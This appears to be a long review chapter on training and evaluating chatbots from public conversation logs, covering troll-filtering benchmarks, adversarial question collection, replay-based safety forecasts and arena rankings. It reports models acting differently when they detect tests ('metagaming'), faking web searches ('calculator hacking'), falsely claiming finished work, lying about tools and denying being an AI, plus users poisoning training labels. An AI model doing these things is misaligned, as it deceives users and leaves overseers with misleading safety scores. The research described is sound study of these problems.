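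Cleverbot answers people with lines that earlier users typed. Rollo Carpenter put the program online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky. Existor, the company that runs it, explains the method in *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) with an example that starts from an empty database. The first user types "hello", and the program stores this as a way to open a conversation. It has no other line stored, so it answers "hello". The user then types "how are you?", which the program stores as a suitable reply to "hello". Once it has more data, it compares the whole conversation so far with stored ones and picks a line that somebody typed at a similar point. In late 2015 it was choosing from 279 million stored exchanges.

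The program can therefore repeat users' questions about itself to other users. If somebody answers its greeting with "Are you a robot?", that question becomes a possible reply to greetings, and the program may later send it to another user. The second user will probably answer, truthfully, that they are human. The program stores that answer too and can send it to a third user who asks, even if nobody has lied or trolled.

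Existor saw something similar when it trained a small recurrent neural network (RNN) on 7.5 million of these exchanges. When told it was not real, the network answered "yes i am," and when told it was an RNN, it answered "no i'm not." Its second choice for that last reply, "my name is cleverbot", was closer to the truth. Existor chose to publish this one sample conversation, so it doesn't show how often the network claimed to be real.

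Existor filtered the stored lines with rules that favoured long, varied conversations and banned most swearing and explicit sexual references, largely by matching hand-made lists of phrases. Such lists catch crude trolling but not a polite question about being a robot. For machine learning, Existor considers the users' side of the log "nearly 100% reliable", because even nonsense is something a human said in that situation. That is reasonable for imitating people who talk to Cleverbot, but an assistant trained the same way would learn to talk like the people testing it.

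Carpenter has called Cleverbot "a conversational Wikipedia" (Live Science, *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*), but Wikipedia has editors who undo vandalism.

### Tay, and Meta's slower approach

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls got to make racist remarks in 2016, is weak evidence about training, although it is the usual warning about learning from the public. A bot can produce an offensive line because training has changed it, because it stores and reuses lines as Cleverbot does, or because a user told it to repeat something. Nobody can say how much of the damage came from learning without a version of Tay trained on the same log minus the trolls' messages. Later researchers cite Tay mostly as proof that hostile users exist. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) contrast it with Xiaoice, another Microsoft chatbot,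 to argue that trolls behave differently from one deployment to the next.

Meta knew this history when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would train on the conversations in large batches rather than while people were chatting, which left time to look for bad data before training.

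Meta's follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), covers 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. The team called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 conversations (26%) met that definition. They admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. The definition also captures toxicity rather than testing, so a user who spent an hour politely trying to find out whether BlenderBot was human would count as standard.

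Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements. They were much less adversarial than the users drawn by the later news coverage, many of whom wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. A developer who had planned the filters around the first group would have been unprepared for the second.

The design of the service probably also matters. Xu and colleagues compare BlenderBot with LIGHT, a text game in which people play a character and are scored on how well they play it. Most players behaved well and rarely discussed whether their partner was a bot.

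BlenderBot's users could give any reply a thumbs up or down, and Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same replies. In standard conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 91.7% of the replies that users had liked and 84.8% of those that had received no reaction. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. A like in an adversarial conversation was therefore still informative, though less so than in a standard one, and some people who abused the bot apparently rated it honestly.

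### Training on what the public wrote

Xu and colleagues first tried several ways of training a small version of BlenderBot on the log. They scored the results with a reward model, a classifier trained to predict whether people would call a reply good. The starting version had an approval rate of 82.9%. When they also trained it to imitate everything the human users had written, approval fell to 79.0%. Imitating all of the bot's own logged replies raised approval to 84.2%. The best single round of training reached 90.4% by using the reward model to sort the bot's replies into good and bad, then making the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so.

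Part of this last gain may not be real, since the same reward model selected the training examples and scored the results. A second measure, overlap with expert-written replies, rose only from 16.3 to 17.5 out of 100.

The added messages came from all users, not just testers, and what a person says to a chatbot is often the wrong thing for the chatbot to say. The fall to 79.0% therefore doesn't measure harm by testers either. In LIGHT, by contrast, both sides play characters, and training on the humans' lines produced large improvements.

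One comparison does isolate the effect of filtering users. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs agreed with a panel of crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Dropping all reactions from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions raised agreement to 82.0%. Training on paid crowdworkers' labels helped far more. About 23,000 of their judgements, a quarter of the number of users' reactions, gave 88.8% agreement, and combining them with the filtered reactions gave 89.2%.

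For the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, the team discarded any positive example from a user who had also written something unsafe. In conversations where the users had said nothing unsafe, crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of its replies, compared with 85.3% of the original's. Users of the public site gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% of the original's. These results are some of the best evidence against the strong claim that testers' conversations spoil a model even after correction. They don't show how much the correction mattered, because Meta didn't train a full-size version without the filter, or one on the standard conversations alone.

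Training the small model on replies sorted by the reward model lowered its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team then took hostile moments from the log and trained the model to answer each with a fixed sentence suggesting a change of subject. Safe replies rose to 99.4%, but overall approval fell to 39.7% because the model began suggesting a change of subject to everybody.

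The team fixed this by varying the sentence to mention the topic at hand and adding friendly conversations in which changing the subject counted as a wrong answer. Safe replies stayed at 99.6% and approval returned to 90.4%. The model needed both hostile and friendly conversations to learn when to deflect.

### SafetyMix: filtering messages or filtering people

The user filters in BlenderBot 3x came from Ju and colleagues, who built a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task is to train a classifier to label messages as safe or unsafe when some of the users supplying the labels are trying to ruin the classifier.

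The team began with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written, 10% of them unsafe. Half of the 30,000 were deliberately hard to classify, such as insults without rude words. For each experiment, the team drew 200 training messages and divided them among invented users, about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls of a single type. Because the team had invented the trolls, it knew which labels were wrong.

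For every filter, the team first splits the training messages into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every message a prediction to compare with the user's own label. A filter by message removes each message where the two disagree. A filter by user removes everything sent by users whose labels disagree with the predictions more often than a set threshold. The combined filter removes all messages from the users with the most frequent disagreements, then removes the other users' messages where the label and prediction disagree. The team trains the final classifier on the remaining messages.

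The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages. The "perfect filter" uses the team's knowledge of which labels were wrong.

| Trolls | What they do | No filter | By message | By user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Do the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
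| Lazy | Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Send only hard, unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's history helps because one disputed label could be an honest mistake by the user or the model, while seven out of ten are unlikely to be. Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels and 65% of a troll's. Filtering by message then discards a fifth of the helpers' labels and keeps about a third of the trolls'. If the developer instead drops every user with at least five disputed labels out of ten, this removes about 90% of trolls and only about 3% of helpers.

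Removing whole users and doing nothing else worked less well, with a 23% error rate for standard trolls. These trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, and losing those messages hurt the classifier because it had only 200 to train on. The combined filter found 83% of the standard trolls' wrong labels, but nearly half of what it removed had been labelled correctly.

Every method failed against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model cannot learn that the labels are wrong because the log contains no correctly labelled examples of the messages these trolls send.

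The team also tried the idea on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 users, which crowdworkers had rated. Combining a message's toxicity score with the average score of the user's other messages identified bad messages better than the message's score alone. Messages that were only off topic or made no sense also counted as bad, so this was only partly a test of finding trolls.

### A sincere user who tests once

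Such a filter would keep a user who tests a system once and otherwise uses it normally. Suppose an astronomer sends ten queries to a literature bot, and one is a quiz question whose answer she already knows. If the filter flags only that query, her rate of suspicious queries is 10%, well below any sensible threshold. The filter then removes at most the quiz question, which is what the developer wants.

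The filter is more likely to wrongly remove the bank customer with the blocked card. Suppose she types "Are you a real person?", gets no clear answer and rings the bank instead. If the filter treats her only message as suspicious, her rate of suspicious messages is 100% and it drops her from the training data. A rule based on rates is most likely to wrongly exclude people with short histories, and public logs contain many of them.

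One remedy is to treat every user as though they had already sent ten messages, two of them suspicious. The customer, whose only message was suspicious, then has three suspicious messages out of 11, or 27%. A troll with seven suspicious messages out of ten has nine out of 20, or 45%. Removing users above 40% would exclude the troll but keep the customer. Ju and colleagues did not test a case like hers, since their invented users all had about ten messages. Even their "part-time" trolls gave wrong labels 80% of the time in the main results.

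A more basic problem is that SafetyMix is designed to find wrong labels, and her question has no label that could be wrong. To use the method on identity probing, a developer would need another model to classify which messages are tests, and the wording of her question would not give that model enough information to classify it.

### Paying people to fool a model

Ju and colleagues had to simulate their trolls. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues used real people and randomly assigned them to tasks, so any difference in the questions came from the task and not from the type of person who chose it.

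Researchers recruited 741 question writers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each writer read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answers in the text. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool a second model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same passages and earned 75 cents per passage. The first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong.

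The team then built training sets of equal size. For each passage where at least one question had fooled BERT, they put the questions that fooled it in one set, the same number chosen at random from everything the BERT group had written in a second, and the same number from the group with no model in a third. They trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on each set and tested them on adversarial questions from earlier research and on 12 other question-answering tests.

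The table shows how often the trained models gave exactly the right answer. The middle columns are averages over the 12 tests.

| Training questions | BERT, 12 tests | RoBERTa, 12 tests | RoBERTa, questions written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with no model | 33.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 30.2% | 42.6% | 21.3% |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 23.4% | 38.0% | 21.9% |

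Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most other tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 tests when trained on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six of them. RoBERTa did better on DROP after training on adversarial questions, but DROP's makers had also collected questions by trying to beat a model.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the attempt to fool a model matters more than success. The table supports this for the gains on adversarial questions, since the failed attempts were about as useful as the successful ones, but the damage on other tests came mostly from keeping only the successes. This matters to anyone who trains only on the failures found in a chatbot's conversation log. Including the testers' unsuccessful questions, which are also in the log, would probably make the training set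 less lopsided.

The adversarial group wrote fewer questions about dates and people, probably because BERT was good at answering them. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets little practice with a kind of question that ordinary people often ask.

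### Why other studies found benefits

Two well-known studies are more encouraging. *Beat the AI* (2020) also collected reading questions that defeated a model. It compared 10,000 such questions for each of three increasingly strong models with 10,000 ordinary questions from the SQuAD dataset. RoBERTa had an F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlapping words) of 82.8 on ordinary SQuAD questions after ordinary training. Its score was 72.1 when it was trained only on questions that had beaten the strongest model, but training on questions that had beaten the weakest model lowered it by less than three points. So far, these results agree with those of Kaushik and colleagues.

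The loss disappeared when the adversarial questions were added to the ordinary ones instead of replacing them. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all 87,599 ordinary questions, and 86.5 when the hardest 10,000 adversarial questions were added. On the hardest questions, its score rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

*Adversarial NLI* found the same result on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on an ordinary test after training on ordinary examples, 83.5% after training only on adversarial ones, and 92.6% after training on both. Replacing some of the ordinary examples with the same number of adversarial ones didn't lower accuracy either.

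Kaushik and colleagues also tried mixing, with a worse result. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT to 23,100 ordinary ones barely changed RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions from the same source (73.5% to 72.6%), but lowered its average on the 12 other tests from 46.6% to 42.2%. When they instead added the same number of questions chosen at random from everything the BERT group had written, the average was 47.0%. With as many new ordinary questions, it was 47.7%.

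Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of test questions. *Beat the AI* and *Adversarial NLI* looked for a drop in performance mainly on ordinary questions like those already in the training set, and including plenty of such questions in training limited that drop. Kaushik and colleagues also tested on questions less like the training set, where including ordinary questions helped less. Adversarial questions also made up a smaller share of the mixed set in *Beat the AI* (about 10%) than in Kaushik's (a third).

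This suggests that testers' messages would do little harm in a bank's training set if the set also had many conversations from the bank's own customers. Relying on the same mixture would be unwise for a new service that has no customer conversations yet.

The studies don't fully agree about failed attempts to fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, examples that had fooled the model were much more useful for training than those that hadn't. Other people had checked only the successful examples for mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. Success is also partly luck. *Beat the AI* retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, and the new copy correctly answered about 19% of the questions that had fooled the original.

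### A useful model from an arena's log

All of those experiments used short questions with one right answer. Simpler evidence exists for open conversation. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log with many conversations from people comparing models. They trained one copy on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the other on 39,000 conversations that were selected by users' votes and came from open models.

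| Model | MT-bench (out of 10) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 3.95 | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations chosen by votes | 5.86 | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned on OpenAI and Anthropic conversations | 6.03 | 47.7% |
| Vicuna | 6.17 | 49.8% |

Vicuna, the same model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, scored slightly higher than the better of the two new models, but it had trained on 11 times as much text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the arena's prompts are about as good as the shared ones, and attribute the lower score of the model trained on votes to the open models' weaker answers. Although the arena's users came to test chatbots, they evidently made enough sensible requests to train a decent one.

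The result is less reassuring about the behaviour that testers might distort. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. According to Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, MT-bench has 80 short conversations, which its makers wrote to cover the common types of question in the arena's log. The model was therefore trained on conversations from the arena and tested on questions modelled on them. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the benchmark questions may also have been in the training data. They didn't train a copy without the testers' messages, so we can't tell from the scores whether those messages helped, hurt or made no difference.

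### When users praise the wrong answer

Users rarely vote on replies or rate them with a thumbs up or down, so recent research has concentrated on what users say next. Liu and colleagues looked for praise and complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than prompts chosen at random. Many were jailbreaks, in which users encouraged the model to go further by congratulating it on breaking its rules. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some of the worst replies in the log.

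Complaints looked more promising, so Liu and colleagues compared several ways of learning from them. In the main methods, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, generated new answers to the logged prompts and was sometimes also given the user's complaint. The table shows the results for Vicuna trained on prompts from the arena. WildBench, the harder benchmark, consists of long requests from WildChat's users.

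| Training | MT-bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Reward praised replies, penalise criticised ones | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| The same, with GPT-4o-mini reading the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 |

Using the complaints in training improved the answers to short questions but made the answers to long ones worse than with no training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid follows them less closely. Testers may have contributed some misleading complaints, but these are unlikely to fully explain the result, because the same thing happened with prompts from WildChat.

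The method for finding feedback was also poor. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that human readers had found in complete conversations, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. The team trained Vicuna and Mistral 7B, which both date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. The team explains that logs from newer models are not available, which is a problem for everybody outside the large companies.

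Newer methods take more of the conversation at face value. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model to move its original reply towards the one it would have given if it had seen the user's next message. The method needs no votes, reward model or labels, and works on raw conversations. This could go wrong if, for example, a hobbyist asks whether the chatbot is a real person, is told that it is an AI, and replies that the chatbot is no fun and should play along. Given that message, a joke looks like the better first answer, and the trained model may then give the same joke to the bank customer.

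*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer to using a person's whole record. It draws on each user's long-term conversation history and reports clear improvements when measured user by user. However, it uses the history to work out what somebody wants, whereas Ju and colleagues used it to decide whether to trust them. The experiments ran on a fixed set of conversations, but the paper recommends continually updating a deployed model from its users. A service that did so would lose the pause for checking that Meta built into BlenderBot 3, and would have to recognise an organised attack while it was happening.

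Other work tries to be more selective about feedback. *DRIFT* (2025) focuses on users' dissatisfaction, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning selectively from interactions. It is unclear whether anyone has publicly used a current model and real conversations to repeat Ju and colleagues' comparison of filtering by message with filtering by user.

### What remains untested for identity probing

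None of these experiments trained the same chatbot with and without identity probing and then checked how it treated a person who sincerely asked about its identity. SafetyMix deals with false labels, Kaushik and colleagues with hard factual questions, and BlenderBot's "adversarial" group with toxic messages.

Meta released BlenderBot 3's conversations, but it intended the bot to play a human character. A crowdworker judging whether the bot's replies were good could reasonably have approved of one that claimed a job and a family, and a reward model trained on such judgements would favour similar replies. A researcher using these conversations would have to judge the replies to identity questions again, by a standard that counts such claims as wrong.

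A cleaner experiment would use random assignment, as Kaushik and colleagues did. Researchers could give everyone the same help-line chatbot, ask half to get a blocked card working, and ask the other half to find out whether they were talking to a machine. They could then fine-tune copies of one model on the first group's conversations, the second group's, a mixture, and the same mixture filtered by message or by user. New participants with a blocked card would try each copy. The researchers would record whether the copy admitted to being an AI when asked and whether the participant reached a human member of staff.

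Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 and seven months on their study, so a university group could do this. The test should include small talk as well as direct questions, since people trying to find out whether they are talking to a machine often use it.

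## Evaluating models on real traffic and on prompts meant to break them

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on messages chosen because they cause trouble, or on a plain sample of recent user messages. OpenAI compared the two approaches in June 2026, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It then checked the forecasts against how the released models behaved, which few studies of test sets can do.

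### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a new OpenAI model on a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older one. If a user had asked the old model for a lasagne recipe and then how to make it without dairy, the team kept the conversation up to the dairy question, removed the old model's answer and had the new model write its own. Because the sample was random, each kind of message came up about as often in the test as in real use. An automated audit searched the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. A grading model then counted how often each known kind occurred, and the team used that rate as its forecast. After the release, the team ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

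The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The team removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files, so the study's rates cover only part of what people do with ChatGPT.

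For comparison, the team made forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the study's 20 kinds of misbehaviour, all nine of which involve forbidden content such as hate or help with a crime. For a third forecast, the team assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

### Better at large changes than at small ones

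In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

There were only 13 cases with larger changes, and three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so the forecast each time was no change. Without the extremism cases, forecasts from real traffic were right in nine of ten cases, and forecasts from the hard prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts did slightly better, with nine right against eight for real traffic.

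The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4. The team finalized them before looking at the outcomes, but later corrected errors in the two comparison forecasts. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Deployment Simulation | Hard prompts | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
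| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | none | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | none | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts from replayed conversations were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast.

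Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that Deployment Simulation would be more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, but the data didn't support it. The method did better in 11 of 20 categories, though not on average. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. A developer who expects a new model to behave much like the old one may therefore gain little from the replay, because its value lies in catching releases that behave differently.

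To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap from the real rates then had to come from artificial conditions, such as tools that responded differently. Next, the team had GPT-5.4 replay GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much error the change in what users wrote added. The artificial conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

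This supports using one month's users to predict the next month's, but both sets of users were on ChatGPT. It is little evidence that users of a hobbyists' website can predict how people will use a bank's help line. The team also measured GPT-5.4's real rates only from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, which leaves out the first week, when the most people are probably trying out the new model.

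### What hard prompts miss, and what they find

GPT-5.4 gave no forbidden answers to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 16 times as high. In other cases, the hard prompts made a real improvement look larger than it was. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on hard prompts about hate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real traffic only halved.

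Errors like these are to be expected, because the prompts came from earlier models' failures, not the new model's. To forecast real rates, the team fitted a line for each category relating hard-prompt scores to real rates. Each line used only the three earlier models, so one unusual model could tilt it a long way.

Hard prompts are still needed to find failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample of traffic. For a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which is another use of importance weighting. Suppose the failure happens only when people ask about mixing medicines, which they do in one conversation in 1,000, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those conversations. Replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten failures, and dividing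 the failure rate by 1,000 then gives the rate for all traffic. This works only if the developer can guess in advance which conversations are dangerous.

Ordinary traffic can reveal failures that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so hard prompts collected from earlier models' failures could not have been chosen to test for it. The team later found that its audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release.

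Replaying also works less well for persistent testers, because their follow-up questions depend on the old model's mistakes. If a tester noticed that the old model mixed up dates and asked about dates again, the new model receives the same follow-up questions even if it handles dates well. The team tried simulating several turns of conversation in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That suggests the problem is small for ChatGPT traffic as a whole, though it could be larger in a log with many testers.

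### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness means a model recognises, or acts as if it recognised, that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when tested than in use will get misleading scores. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or an evaluation. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test. They also searched it for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

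| Conversations | Labelled an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The model could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, but it could identify nearly every conventional test. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

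Users' own test messages might also make a model act as though it were being evaluated, but this is conjecture. The main hint comes from Williams and colleagues, who report that the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations largely came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments. They call this observation anecdotal and give no count.

Even if this is right, it shows only that a model can identify such users when a researcher asks it to. Nobody asked the copy that was answering the user, and its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 0.018% of real conversations. If all of those were among the 5.38% that looked like evaluations, the model mentioned a test in about one in 300 of them. It could also have noticed a test without mentioning it.

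Some research instruments don't clearly distinguish curious users from formal evaluations. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) sometimes counts a model's speculation about the user's motives as evaluation awareness. A prompt in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) has a judge choose between "a real person trying to solve an actual problem" and an evaluation of the system's capabilities, but a hobbyist who asks a chatbot riddles fits neither description.

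In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could take sincere requests from a log, put a riddle or a question about the capital of India before half of them, and see whether the model answers that half more cautiously. If it did, a safety score from a log full of testers would be too high, and giving the tests less weight would remove only part of the error, because some testers later ask for real help in the same conversation.

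### An old public log as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead. These conversations are two to three years old, and the dataset includes many power users and pasted jailbreaks. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, wrote new final answers, and graders checked them for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

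Forecasts based on WildChat were better than its reputation suggests. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although nobody could have recorded that behaviour in 2023.

Individual forecasts could be much worse, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, but the rates span four orders of magnitude, so a log can achieve part of that just by showing that false claims about tools are common and extremism is rare, which is true of every model. Ranking the models within one kind of misbehaviour is harder, and the average correlation there was 0.57. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models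 would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For ordinary failures in conversation, such as harassment or sexual content, the log came within a factor of about three in most categories without any correction. If a rough frequency is good enough, this result counts against the strong version of the concern about testers, that a developer who evaluates on a log like this gets a wrong score. The result is much weaker support for using such a log to choose between two similar models, because a small error can reverse their order.

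WildChat gave poor estimates for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents (models that use tools and carry out longer tasks). These include lying about tools, falsely claiming to have finished work and promising to work in the background. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest, although a category with almost no observed failures can inflate this ratio. The likely reason is that WildChat contains few conversations with agents, which reweighting cannot fix. The number of testers probably has little to do with it.

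Neither study compared forecasts with and without WildChat's test messages. About 3% of the sampled conversations consisted of a single greeting, and Sheahan and Carroll could have removed those and other recognisable tests to see whether the errors shrank. None of their categories covers a model that denies being an AI, though the closest covers claims of real-world experience, such as taking a holiday or owning something. Even with private data, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was less than half the real rate.

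The companion study also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether anything in each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

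So ordinary messages and prompts meant to break a model can produce nearly the same ranking. This happens whenever some models handle both better than others do, which is plausible for models released at different times. Another explanation, from Sheahan and Carroll, is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures such as making things up. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though a second OpenAI judge gave almost the same order. The agreement between the two rankings is little help to a developer comparing models of similar quality that have different weak points.

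### Rankings made by people who came to compare

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming or AI, which the paper attributes to the many developers among the visitors.

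Some prompts were plainly tests. More than 1,000 contained only a greeting, and visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time, though the answers often hardly differed. Another 205 asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a well-known question that language models often get wrong. Jung and colleagues warn that both kinds of prompt can distort the rankings.

The distortion from these prompts alone is probably small, because they make up about 1% of the votes. If visitors voted at random on greetings, a model that won 60% of its other comparisons would win about 59.9% overall. Quiz questions that look like ordinary requests could matter more, but nobody has counted them.

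Small errors can still change the order when models are close. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth on Arena's website in May 2026. By the usual formula, the leader would win about 57% of votes against the model in fiftieth place, though Moondra and colleagues put the figure at 53%. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change the order of the top models. However, those votes were chosen for their effect on the ranking, and removing votes on greetings is unlikely to have the same effect.

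The mix of subjects has a clearer effect. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 subjects and compared the ranking in each with the overall one. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked nineteenth overall but first in mathematics. A company that mainly processes data would therefore choose badly if it relied on the overall ranking.

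Reweighting by subject seems to help less when choosing among the very best models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) analyzed 3,325 votes on five leading models and found that broad prompt categories did little to predict which model would win. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that rankings shift with the type of prompt, but that many of the apparent differences could be noise.

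A user's language may affect model rankings more than the subject of the conversation does. When Moondra and colleagues grouped about 89,000 votes by language, votes within each group agreed far more than votes overall, while grouping by task made little difference. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Part of this is probably chance, because some groups had as few as 50 votes to rank all the models, though random groups of votes did not produce such sharp rankings. A developer who removed every test from the data but ignored language could still pick the wrong model for Arabic speakers.

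Votes also measure what visitors like, which isn't always what is right. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 mathematical questions with checkable answers. When one model was right and the other wrong, visitors chose the right answer 74% of the time, making mistakes on problems such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Someone who asks a question only to compare two chatbots has little reason to check the arithmetic, whereas someone working out a tax bill will probably find out if it is wrong. The data can't confirm this, since Arena doesn't ask why people came.

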